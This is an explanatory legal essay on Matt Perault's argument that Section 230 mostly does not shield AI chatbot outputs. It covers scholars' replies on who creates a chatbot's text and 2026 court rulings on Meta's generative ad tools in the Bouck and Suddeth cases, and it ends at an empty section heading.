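# Matt Perault's "Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT" and liability for AI outputs

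## Section 230 and Perault's argument that chatbots fall outside it

Section 230 is a 1996 US statute that protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. In an example from Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the victim of a libel on Facebook can sue the person who wrote it but not Meta, which runs the site. Search engines, social networks and video sites developed under this protection. In February 2023, the technology policy scholar Matt Perault argued that it would mostly not cover chatbots.

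OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write responses to prompts. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) argued that such a product helps create the text it shows people, so the company behind it will usually have no immunity when someone sues over that text. He thought this was the likely reading of the law but a harmful one, and he proposed a narrow, temporary immunity for LLMs.

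The question was new and had just become practical. ChatGPT was less than three months old. That same month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft announced a version of Bing that could write emails and plan holidays, and Google announced a chatbot, Bard. Until then, search engines had mostly answered queries with links to other people's pages, so they could easily defend themselves under Section 230. VentureBeat's *Could Big Tech be liable for generative AI output?* reported the Washington Post's view that nobody knew whether that defense would still work once search engines wrote their own answers.

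When the online publication Lawfare ran the essay on February 22, 2023, Perault was running the University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy, and he had earlier led global policy development at Facebook. He is now head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, where, according to a16z's profile *Matt Perault*, he oversees policy strategy and helps the firm's portfolio companies. Lawfare now prints his newer job title beneath the essay, so readers may wrongly assume he worked for the firm when he wrote it. His reading of the statute goes against the interests of the companies he now advises, but his view that Congress should shield them fits those interests, though he held it before he took the job.

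The essay became a journal article within the year. According to CJR's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024), Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar then at UCLA, had convened legal experts for a virtual symposium on AI and free speech. The *Journal of Free Speech Law* published Perault's *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* in its symposium on the subject. The article's introduction repeats the essay's, except that it says earlier technologies had a shield for "user-generated content", where the essay said only "content". The added word makes the sentence more exact, since the argument depends on who generated the content.

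### The statute

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), treated an online service as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The statute's central sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines both terms.

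An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service, system or software provider that lets many users reach a computer server. Courts read this definition broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist among the services that qualify, and notes that libraries and employers can too.

An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. One company can be both a content provider and an interactive computer service. A newspaper's website is an interactive computer service when it hosts readers' comments and a content provider when it runs its own articles, so it has immunity only for the comments. Perault once blurs this by writing that LLMs are content providers "rather than" interactive computer services. The slip doesn't weaken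 his argument, because immunity depends on who developed the particular text the plaintiff is suing over.

When a company invokes Section 230, Perault explains, the judge asks three questions:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Does the plaintiff want to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker?
3. Does the claim rest on content from another information content provider?

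The defense fails if the answer to any of these questions is no. The answer to the first should easily be yes for a chatbot that millions of people reach through a server. The answer to the second depends on the lawsuit. A libel claim plainly treats the defendant as a publisher, but a claim about something other than publishing may not. Perault bases his argument on the third question.

Congress excluded federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and certain sex trafficking claims from Section 230's immunity, so the statute would not block a copyright suit against an AI company even if Perault is wrong about chatbots.

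Losing Section 230 immunity removes a defense but does not by itself make a company liable. The plaintiff must still prove a claim under some other law. In a libel suit, for example, a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In the Supreme Court case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), as the Congressional Research Service points out, Twitter defeated claims under the Anti-Terrorism Act regardless of whether Section 230 protected it. Perault sometimes blurs the distinction between losing immunity and being liable, as when he writes of "finding LLMs liable for content" although he has argued only that their companies cannot use Section 230 as a defense.

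### The argument

Perault does not number his steps, but his reasoning comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. The immunity covers only information that another information content provider supplied.
2. Anyone responsible for developing a piece of information, even "in part", is a content provider of that information.
3. An LLM that drafts text at a user's request, or summarizes search results, develops that text at least in part.
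4. So the company that offers the LLM cannot use Section 230 against a claim based on that text.

The first two premises follow the statute closely. The words "in part" do a lot of work in the second. A user who types a prompt also contributes to the answer, and a company might hope to pass responsibility to that user. But if partial responsibility is enough to make someone a content provider, the user's share does not cancel the company's. (One change to the law that Perault considers is simply to delete those two words.)

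For the third premise, which concerns technology, Perault contrasts chatbots with Twitter and Google Search. Twitter's users write the tweets, and Twitter stores and displays them. Most Google Search results "simply identify existing websites". A chatbot asked for a short biography of a local politician, however, composes sentences that may never have existed before. Perault finds it "difficult to imagine" a court deciding that the chatbot did not at least partly develop that text.

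Perault then allows an exception that the essay's title omits. If a search engine uses an LLM only to rank results or to choose which passage of a web page to highlight, he writes, a court might well find that use protected, even though the model is the same. In his view, protection therefore depends on how the model is used and whose words the reader ends up with. About a week later, he told Marketplace in *ChatGPT is a content host and creator* (2023) that generative AI falls outside the statute "in many circumstances," but added, "Not all; it's a product-specific inquiry."

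The exception has decent support. On ranking, the Congressional Research Service reports that most courts so far have held that Section 230 bars claims over "neutral" algorithms, meaning those that treat the disputed content like any other. On highlighting, even Eric Schnapper, the lawyer arguing against Google in the Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Google*, accepted that a search engine would not be liable for a snippet calling John Doe a shoplifter if it had copied the words from someone else's page. According to the transcript that Hendrix (2023) republished in *Transcript*, Schnapper's reason was that "they didn't write that".

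Summaries are a harder case, and Perault groups them with drafting without much discussion. The statute's definition of "interactive computer service" includes any "access software provider", a term that Congress defined to cover makers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that translate or reorganize it. Perault quotes the first definition but does not discuss the second. A faithful summary of a web page looks much like a digest, and the second definition suggests that Congress had in mind tools that process other people's text without becoming its authors. Still, being an access software provider is not enough to establish immunity, because a company can be a content provider at the same time. The case for immunity is much weaker where the summary contains a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces without a source for it. If the summary accuses someone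 of a crime and the web page never did, it is hard to name another provider who made the accusation.

### *Gonzalez v. Google*

The Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez* on February 21, 2023, the day before Perault's essay appeared. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, had sued Google because YouTube recommended the group's videos. The question for the Court was whether Section 230 protects such recommendations. Generative AI came up only because Justice Neil Gorsuch used it as an example.

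Gorsuch began with the definition of an access software provider. He asked Schnapper to assume that a service that picks, chooses, analyzes or digests content normally keeps its protection, and becomes a content provider only by doing something beyond that. Turning to what he understood to be Schnapper's argument, he said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", which would go beyond picking or digesting and "is not protected". He immediately added "let's assume that's right" and asked what would follow for YouTube.

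Gorsuch's remark was therefore an assumption he made to reach a different question. The Washington Examiner ran the headline *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*, and Perault also reported Gorsuch as stating that LLMs would likely not receive protection, though he quoted the line about assuming it. VentureBeat more accurately called the remark a hypothetical. What a justice says during questioning binds no court, but Gorsuch's reasoning is still useful. It ties Perault's third premise to the statute's text more firmly than Perault did, because it separates generating content from handling it. It also treats "digesting" as protected, which fits poorly with Perault's treatment of summaries.

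At the same argument, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson complained that the lawyers were conflating immunity with liability. She said she did not see three elements in the statute, only "literally a sentence". On the reading she explored, that sentence only stops courts from holding a website liable for failing to block or remove other people's content. Perault's three questions would then be the wrong test, but his conclusion would be stronger, because someone who sues over a chatbot's own text is not complaining that the company failed to remove someone else's content.

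None of this became law, because in May 2023 the Court decided the case in a short unsigned opinion that declined to rule on Section 230. It vacated the lower court's judgment and sent the case back, as the docket in Certpool's *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC* shows. *Taamneh*, decided the same day, had rejected very similar claims under the anti-terrorism law, so the Gonzalez family had little basis for a suit regardless of what the immunity covered. Perault had written that a win for the plaintiffs would create a "beachhead for liability" where platforms use algorithms to surface content. The plaintiffs did not get that win, and lower courts had to apply their existing tests to AI output.

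### Two thin steps

Those tests expose a gap in the third premise. Perault concedes that the meaning of developing content "in part" is "not entirely clear", and relies on a ruling against a website that had supplied its users with "pre-populated answers". He does not discuss the test that courts generally use, under which a service must have contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Showing that a model wrote the words does not quite meet that test. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, it supplies both the words and what makes them unlawful. But if a user types in a false accusation against a neighbor and asks for a polished letter, the lie comes from the user even though the model drafts every sentence.

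Perault sounded much less confident than "difficult to imagine" in an interview with Marketplace. Asked whether there was room to say that chatbots do not create content, since they draw on text that people have already put online, he answered, "I certainly think that there is", and said he expected active litigation over it.

The other gap is between the third premise and the conclusion. Perault writes that ChatGPT and other LLMs are information content providers, and concludes that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google cannot use Section 230. But the statute defines an information content provider as a "person or entity" responsible for the information, and a model is a piece of software. If his claim is taken literally and the model itself is the provider, its company could argue that the text came from *another* provider and claim the immunity. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that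 a company is responsible for what its model writes.

This is easy to grant when one company trains the model, runs it and offers it to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but it is less obvious when several companies share the work. Microsoft built Bing's chat feature on OpenAI's technology, and many startups build apps on models they did not train. Such a startup could argue that the offending text came from the model's developer, and the developer could answer that the startup wrote the instructions and chose how to use the model. Perault worries about what liability would do to small companies, but he gives no rule for deciding which company developed the text.

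## Who creates a chatbot's output: the scholars' replies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Ruth Keller, the treasurer of a small charity, and it falsely answers that she embezzled money. If Keller sues the company behind the chatbot for libel, the company's Section 230 defense depends on Perault's third premise, which concerns whether the model developed the accusation, at least in part. The scholars who addressed this question in 2023 disagreed, but they all worked from the same test, which came from a court case about a website that matched roommates.

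### The material contribution test

The test comes from *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Roommates.com matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for one. To join, subscribers had to use drop-down menus to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to state their preferences on the same points. The site also invited them to describe themselves in a blank "Additional Comments" box. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the company did online what the law forbids a housing broker to do in person.

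The judges held that the company had no immunity for the required questions, or for the profiles it assembled from the answers, because it wrote the questions, supplied the short list of answers and turned away anyone who would not choose one. It kept its immunity for the comment box. Some subscribers used the box to ask for white roommates, but the company had not prompted these requests, and it published them unchanged.

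To justify the difference, the judges had to define "development". They reasoned that if the word covered every way of adding to content, little of the immunity would remain, since almost anything a website does adds something. They therefore read it as "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's post stays immune, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses the immunity, because the deletion makes the message libelous.

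The opinion also relies on the idea of a neutral tool, one that works the same way for any query. An ordinary search engine provides only such a tool, even when someone types "white roommate" into it for an unlawful purpose. The judges added that close cases should be decided in the website's favor. Three dissenting judges complained that the majority had rewritten the statute's definition and left companies without a clear rule.

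Roommates.com argued that its subscribers were responsible for their profiles because they took the last step before publication. The Ninth Circuit answered that a projectionist also presses the last button before a film starts, but that does not make the projectionist the film's sole producer. Subscribers were content providers, but the company could be one too. This reasoning matters for chatbots because it means a company cannot avoid responsibility for content just by pointing to the user.

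### Miers's reply and Volokh's answer

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied to Perault in March 2023 in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it and that OpenAI does not encourage unlawful prompts, so the chat window is like the comment box in *Roommates.com*. She also argued that ChatGPT's output consists entirely of third-party information taken from the web, which the model only repackages, much as a search engine does with snippets and autocomplete suggestions.

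Her main authority on snippets was the Sixth Circuit's *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc.* (2016). Colin O'Kroley had searched for his own name on Google and found the words "indecency with a child" next to it, separated by an ellipsis, though he had never been involved in such a case. A Texas service that summarizes court opinions had listed his lawsuit directly after one about child indecency, and the preview ran the two together. He sued for $19.2 trillion and lost. Google had removed some spaces and changed the font, but the judges regarded this as ordinary editing.

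*O'Kroley* helps a chatbot less than Miers suggested. O'Kroley argued that the ellipsis connected him to the crime, and the Sixth Circuit rejected this because the ellipsis was already in the Texas service's text and Google had not added it. The judges therefore did not decide what would happen if a search engine created the misleading connection itself, which is Keller's situation if no one accused her before the chatbot did.

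The other two comparisons have a similar weakness. Roommates.com published its subscribers' comments as they wrote them, while a chatbot answers a prompt with new text. For autocomplete, Miers relied on *Obado v. Magedson*, where a federal district court reasoned that a suggested search term shows only that other people have connected a name with certain words. The sentence "Ruth Keller embezzled money" instead asserts that she did it.

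Miers acknowledged that she was also disagreeing with the statute's two authors, Senator Ron Wyden and the former congressman Chris Cox. Cox told the Washington Post in 2023, in a remark quoted by Reason, that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Courts need not follow what a law's authors say about it 27 years later, and Cox assumes the disputed point, that ChatGPT creates the content. Still, his remark makes it harder to argue that Congress meant to protect tools like ChatGPT.

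Eugene Volokh answered the argument about sources most directly. He published the Section 230 part of his draft article "Large Libel Models?" on The Volokh Conspiracy as *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He agreed that a model's word choices derive from other people's writing, but pointed out that everyone's do. Courts have held bloggers immune for copying a whole defamatory post from another site. But a blogger who arranges single words from many pages into a new accusation has created that accusation, and Volokh saw no reason to treat an AI company differently.

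Volokh also argued that immunity for a chatbot's company would leave Keller with nobody to sue, whereas the victim of an ordinary online libel can at least in theory sue whoever wrote it. He reads the statute as protecting intermediaries from liability for other people's messages, and he does not consider a company an intermediary when its product composes the message.

### One accusation, four origins

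The disagreement is narrower than it appears from these arguments. In *Authorbots* (2023), law professor Derek Bambauer and computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu sorted a chatbot's possible libels by where they come from. They thought Section 230 would protect ChatGPT's makers "in many cases". For Keller, their answer depends on where the accusation came from.

In the simplest case, the model invented the accusation, and nothing in its training data links Keller to a theft. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, give a real example in which the older, 3.5 version of ChatGPT output the false claim that Mark Lemley himself was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, and the three suspect that the model turned this association into an accusation. Bambauer and Surdeanu think the company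 probably has no immunity for such text. Volokh agrees, and Perault's premises lead to the same result. Only Miers, in 2023, would have protected the company. She would have had to rely on the user's input, since no third party had accused Keller of anything, but a user who typed "Who is Ruth Keller?" supplied only a name.

Now suppose a blogger falsely wrote that Keller took the charity's money, and the chatbot paraphrases the claim. Bambauer and Surdeanu expect immunity here, because most courts have treated restating and summarizing as a publisher's ordinary work, and the model has added no new meaning. Miers would agree, and so does Volokh, more cautiously, writing that a company "may still be immune" for an accurate restatement. Taken literally, Perault's premises imply no immunity, because the model drafted the sentence. But the material contribution test weakens his argument most in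 this case, because the blogger supplied everything that makes the sentence libelous. The precedents do not settle the question. *O'Kroley* was about copied text, and *Batzel v. Smith*, which Bambauer and Surdeanu also cite, involved an editor's minor changes to an email, so neither court had to consider a complete rewrite. A paraphrase can also easily change the meaning. If the blogger wrote only that money was missing while Keller was treasurer, "Keller embezzled" is a new accusation, and the model has done much the same thing as the editor who deleted "not".

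If the chatbot repeats the blogger's sentence almost word for word, everyone's reasoning favors the company. In Volokh's example, a blogger who copies a post is immune, and Perault expected protection for a search engine that uses a model to pick out a passage from someone else's page. But copying is hard to prove, because a model may generate a sentence that happens to match an existing one, and ChatGPT, as Bambauer and Surdeanu describe it, keeps no record of where its answers come from. They expect courts to treat a match as retrieval anyway. A company that finds the blogger's post in its training data can then defend itself and also remove the post, which they consider a useful incentive. The company could lose protection if the source was never meant for the internet, because under *Roommates.com* someone who publishes material that its author did not offer for posting online counts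 as a developer of it. Bambauer and Surdeanu set this problem aside because they understood ChatGPT's training data to come only from the internet, but it would arise for a model trained on private letters.

The hardest situation is one that Bambauer and Surdeanu imagine, in which a chatbot gives a harmless answer to a neutral question but a defamatory one to a leading question. They found no case like it. A court might decide that the model materially contributed to the defamation, or it might call the chatbot a neutral tool and leave the user to face the lawsuit. Bambauer and Surdeanu think the decision would depend partly on how often the chatbot defames people when users don't lead it to, which could be measured.

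Prompts vary widely in how much they lead the model. Henderson and colleagues list four prompts about an invented man, which can be adapted to Keller. "What can you tell me about Ruth Keller?" doesn't suggest any wrongdoing. "What crimes has Ruth Keller committed?" presupposes a crime but doesn't name one, so the model would still be adding the embezzlement. If the user asks for facts to support the claim that she embezzled, the user has supplied the accusation and the model invents the evidence. If the user asks for a short story about an embezzler called Ruth Keller and then passes it off as news, Henderson and colleagues would hold the user responsible, not the company. They offer the list as a guide to who has made a false factual claim, which is a question about liability, but it also helps with immunity because it separates what the user supplied from what the model added.

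Miers's argument about the user is strongest when the accusation is already in the prompt. Under Perault's reading of "in part", the company would still lose immunity because the model drafted the text, but under *Roommates.com* a company that only polishes the user's lie has a good defense. The defense weakens with every detail the model adds. If the user writes that Keller stole and the model adds a sum, a bank account and a quotation from a prosecutor, those are new false statements. Under Volokh's reasoning, the company would have no immunity for them but could still have it for the words the user typed. Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Reason, has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent.

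### What better models do to the argument

Both papers that favored immunity relied on a description of the technology that is now outdated. Bambauer and Surdeanu wrote that "People reason; GPTs regurgitate" and called ChatGPT an autocomplete tool "on steroids." Miers thought it was functionally close to an ordinary search engine. These views date from early 2023. Current models work through long problems in many steps and reach results that appear in none of their sources, so "remixing" no longer describes much of what they do.

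P. Orin Zack, a reader, raised this problem in the comments under Miers's article, asking what would happen once a model could draw a conclusion that was not already online. Miers replied that the remix argument "isn't the strongest" and that she would rather rely on the user, who starts the process with a query. She added that if an AI acted entirely on its own, without human prompting, "who knows." Better models therefore undercut her argument about sources, and models that work for long stretches on a brief instruction also weaken her argument about users.

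How clever the model is doesn't change the outcome for the accurate paraphrase or the near copy, because the accusation still came from the blogger. Volokh's argument doesn't depend on whether models reason either, because a person who strings words together without thinking can still write a libel.

### Different systems, different answers

Bambauer and Surdeanu sorted individual statements, but a company has to choose a design before it knows what its product will output. Henderson and colleagues therefore compared kinds of system. In their view, a baseline model, which has only learned to imitate patterns in its training text, will often lack immunity because it generates new content. A system that can only quote existing pages is much safer, though not completely safe. They describe one that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical site's list of things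 *not* to do. Every word came from the site, but the system reversed the meaning by dropping the context.

Retrieval-augmented generation falls between the two. Such a system looks up relevant documents and then writes an answer from them, so it resembles a search engine until it adds something that none of the documents contains. If it writes that Keller embezzled and links to a newspaper that did not report this, the link may add to the harm, because readers will think the newspaper is the source.

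When a company hires and directs people to rate a model's answers or write better ones for it to learn from, the output looks more like the company's own speech. Bambauer and Surdeanu noticed this too, and thought that OpenAI "might well" lose the immunity because it used human trainers. But this kind of feedback is also one of the main ways of making a model less likely to defame anyone, so a company that leaves its model alone could be better protected than one that tries to fix it. That is close to the problem that Congress passed Section 230 to solve. Henderson and colleagues consider another part of the statute, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. They argue that a company should not face greater liability because it tried to remove false statements. But they doubt that this provision would cover answers the company wrote itself, and it is hard to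 see how it could protect a company from liability for an accusation that its model added.

### Could the chatbot be the other provider?

Perault's wording seems to allow the chatbot itself to count as the other provider, in which case the company would keep its immunity even if the model invented everything. Reason raises this possibility, noting that Google's parent company trains the Gemini chatbot and sets its limits but cannot predict its every answer.

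The statute's phrase "person or entity" weighs against this view. Henderson and colleagues point out that an AI system is not a person, has no money and cannot be sued. They expect courts to treat deploying the system as the company's own act. A lawyer similarly told Fortune (2025) that the output comes from "the platform's code and product—not a third party's".

This also closes most of the gap in Perault's argument between what a model writes and what its company is responsible for. A company that denies responsibility for its model's sentence about Keller still needs to name another provider. It has nobody to name if the user asked a neutral question, no source accused Keller, and the software is not a person or entity. The immunity then fails even if the company never counts as the sentence's developer. Being unable to foresee the sentence may help the company later, when Keller has to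 prove fault, but it doesn't make anyone else the provider.

The objection is stronger when one company offers the chatbot and another made the model. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, which offered a chat service running only models that others had made. They think such a host would probably be immune and the model's maker might not be. This is the most natural reading when the host passes on the output unchanged. Immunity is less clear for a startup whose own instructions to the model might contribute to the libel.

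### Miers changes her mind

Miers no longer holds the view she defended in 2023. By September 2025 she was teaching law at the University of Akron. In a podcast conversation that year (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Miers 2025, in *Scaling Laws*), she said that in her reply to Perault she had failed to separate whether Section 230 applied from whether she wanted it to, and had been "willing to sort of find the argument".

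Reading computer science research had shifted her view. Developers, she said, decide what text a model learns from, how much of each kind and in what order. During fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, they decide what good answers look like, for instance on climate change. She now compared developers to newspaper editors and thought their choices explained why Grok and ChatGPT answer the same question differently. In her 2023 article, she had already accepted that OpenAI would probably lose the immunity if it hard-coded unlawful answers into ChatGPT, but she now traced more of the output to the developers.

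In January 2026, Reason reported her conclusion that AI providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of what their chatbots produce, which puts them outside the immunity. This is nearly the same as Perault's third premise. She finds it hard to justify holding the company liable, however, when users deliberately get around reasonable safeguards. She also does not want a blanket rule against immunity for AI. At a panel that Andre Hiroki reported on for the Future of Free Speech, a free-expression think tank, she warned that such a rule could apply to the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's content.

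Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who took part in the podcast, was not fully persuaded. She pointed out that engineers say their own models surprise them. Miers answered that most hallucinations have traceable causes in a product's design, and that companies facing libel suits benefit from describing their models as black boxes.

DiResta's point has some force in Keller's case. Developers may well choose how a chatbot discusses climate change, but nobody at the company chose to accuse a charity's treasurer. Volokh's simpler argument explains the invented accusation better than editorial control does, because it needs only that the company's product put the accusation together. But Miers's new view offers AI companies a defense that Volokh's argument does not. If outputs express the developers' editorial choices, they are the developers' own speech, which she argues the First Amendment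 protects. A company that adopts this defense will find it hard to claim in the same lawsuit that the words came from somebody else.

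## What courts have decided since 2023

As of December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes, and no trial court appears to have ruled on it directly. Perault expected active litigation over the question, but most chatbot lawsuits have been about other issues. The rulings that come closest to testing his argument are about Meta's tools for making advertisements.

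### Two rulings on the same day

On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal trial court for Northern California, ruled in two cases about pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters promote a cheap stock and sell their own shares once their victims' purchases have driven up the price. The fraudsters in these cases ran ads on Facebook and Instagram that seemed to come from real financial professionals. People who clicked were sent to WhatsApp groups, where someone urged them to buy. Meta, which owns all three services, asked Seeborg to dismiss both suits under Section 230. He dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* but let *Bouck v. Meta* proceed.

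The *Bouck* plaintiffs bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings that became nearly worthless. They blamed three of Meta's advertising tools. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes Seeborg's description of them. Flexible Format chooses the images and layout that Meta predicts will work best. Dynamic Creative recombines an advertiser's pictures, videos and text into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and to generate or alter images. The plaintiffs alleged that the fraudsters used these tools to make, among other things, at least 86 versions of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America.

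Seeborg applied the material contribution test. The ads were unlawful because they contained false statements, so Meta's immunity depended on whether it had helped make those statements. He pointed to an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns." The tool used that phrase but also produced ads that addressed people "living paycheck to paycheck" and offered them steady income from a "proven system," none of which the journalist had supplied. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such lines without the fraudsters' "inspiration," but he considered the language "still the creation of Meta."

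The fraudsters in *Bouck* resemble the user who types a lie about Ruth Keller and gets back a version with extra false details. They had the idea of promising impossible returns, and the tool allegedly added more promises. Seeborg's reasoning therefore supports a narrower claim than Perault's third premise. Under that reasoning, a company has no immunity for false statements that its model adds, but the ruling leaves open whether the company is immune when its model only rewords a user's lie.

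In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs were financial professionals whose identities the fraudsters had stolen. One scheme used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, and quotations falsely attributed to him to promote a Chinese healthcare company whose stock later lost about 90 percent of its value within minutes. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had helped develop the ads by using algorithms to push them to more people. But the plaintiffs themselves said that the fraudsters had uploaded the pictures and false quotations.

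Seeborg rejected the argument in *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He followed two Ninth Circuit decisions that treated a platform's features as tools for other people's communication. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019) concerned a website whose features allegedly facilitated a fatal drug sale, and *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) concerned a dating app on which an underage boy met men who assaulted him. Seeborg found Meta's delivery system "content neutral" too, even if it helped the fraud succeed.

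Seeborg wrote that the *Bouck* plaintiffs had alleged that Meta's AI developed "the ultimate content of the fraudulent ads", while the *Suddeth* plaintiffs had alleged nothing similar. This distinction fits the exception that Perault made for models that only rank or select. *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) also fits it. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the same court held in *Ryan* that a website keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts.

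*Suddeth* also addressed Section 230's exclusion for intellectual property law. The plaintiffs argued that it covered their claims over stolen names and faces. Seeborg disagreed because Ninth Circuit precedent limits the exclusion to established federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. In that circuit, it doesn't cover state laws against using someone's likeness without permission, so a person whom an AI tool imitates may still have to overcome a Section 230 defense.

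### What the plaintiffs still had to prove

Neither ruling established what Meta's tools had done. Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. Because Section 230 is a defense, Meta had to show that it applied. Plaintiffs can survive this stage by alleging facts that leave the defense open to dispute. The Reuters experiment showed what Advantage+ Creative could write, but the *Bouck* plaintiffs would still have had to prove that it wrote false statements in the ads that misled them.

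Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), where the allegations were vaguer. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, had sued over ads that used his name and face to sell fraudulent cryptocurrency investments. A California state court dismissed the suit in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. Forrest amended the complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court. Forrest alleged that Meta's software "ultimately determines what the completed, paid-for ads will look like." The judge acknowledged that Forrest did not clearly explain how the tools worked, but let the case continue because the tools "could at least potentially" have contributed to what made the ads illegal.

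*Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticized this as too generous to Forrest. In the much older *Goddard v. Google*, Google kept its immunity although the plaintiff said that Google's suggestions had contributed to fraudulent ads. Goldman thought other judges would have made Forrest specify what Meta had added. The criticism has less force against *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs identified a tool that writes sentences. But Seeborg also read *Forrest* as holding that optimizing an ad's appearance is enough to lose the immunity. That is hard to reconcile with the material contribution test, since a better layout makes a lie more persuasive but not more false. It is also hard to reconcile with *Suddeth*, where making the fraud more effective was not enough to lose the immunity.

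Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers writing for the firm Katten, object to *Bouck*. They argue that a generative tool should count as neutral because it depends on what the user asks for and works the same way whether the purpose is lawful or not. Miers said much the same about ChatGPT in 2023. But a tool can treat every user alike and still write a false sentence that no user supplied. According to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, on Tushnet's blog, Seeborg's answer was that the statute lets a service structure the information users provide, but not "create the information itself."

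In August 2026, the court in *Forrest* found that Meta had failed to preserve data about how its tools altered the scam ads. The court called this "gross negligence" and said that any reasonable social media company would know such data was central to a Section 230 defense. Where an ad's delivery records are incomplete, the court will now infer that every change the tools created for it appeared in a version that users saw. This inference may help Forrest show what Meta contributed to the ads. The same reasoning could create problems for a chatbot company that keeps no record of how its model produced an answer.

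Other plaintiffs are also getting past this early stage. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarizes the two lawyers' view that courts have become more reluctant to apply the immunity on a motion to dismiss. Seeborg also let Suddeth and the other advisers rewrite their complaint. They then dropped their claims about the ads, so the revised suit is no longer much of a test for AI-written ads. They also conceded that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats. According to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026), Meta called this concession "fatal", and Seeborg heard arguments on its second motion in August.

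### *Bouck* loses anyway

On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying securities. The plaintiffs' state-law claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud had survived in March.

The plaintiffs had created the new problem by arguing, to defeat Section 230 immunity, that some of the false statements were Meta's own. Meta replied that they were then suing over false statements by Meta that had led them to buy stock, and that the 1998 law forbids such suits. The plaintiffs responded that the statements in the ads were not material to their decision to buy. Seeborg answered that the 1998 law barred the suit if the statements were material, and that the claims failed anyway if they were not. In July, another judge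 of the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo," in which plaintiffs get around Section 230 and then lose on the claim itself. The *Bouck* plaintiffs could in theory bring a federal securities claim, though Goldman doubts they will. The dismissal did not withdraw Seeborg's reasoning about AI-written ads, but that reasoning binds no other court. The securities law would not affect someone like Keller, who lost her reputation but bought no stock.

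She would have to prove fault, however, and the March ruling in *Bouck* raised the difficult question of what a company knows when software reviews its ads. To prove that Meta had aided the fraud, the plaintiffs had to show that Meta knew about it. Seeborg thought a jury could infer this because the ads were "facially ridiculous" and had passed Meta's review. One advertised daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. Meta replied that software did much of the reviewing, which Seeborg found "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. He even thought Meta might have acquired knowledge when a fraudster asked the AI tool to make such an ad. Goldman complained that Seeborg had been superficial about when a machine "knows" something. A post on Tushnet's blog objected that the ruling penalizes a company for using automated review when it could have chosen not to review ads at all. If other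 courts follow Seeborg, people suing over AI outputs will find it easier to prove what a company knew, but the June dismissal ended the case before anyone could test his view at trial.

### Chatbot cases decided on other grounds

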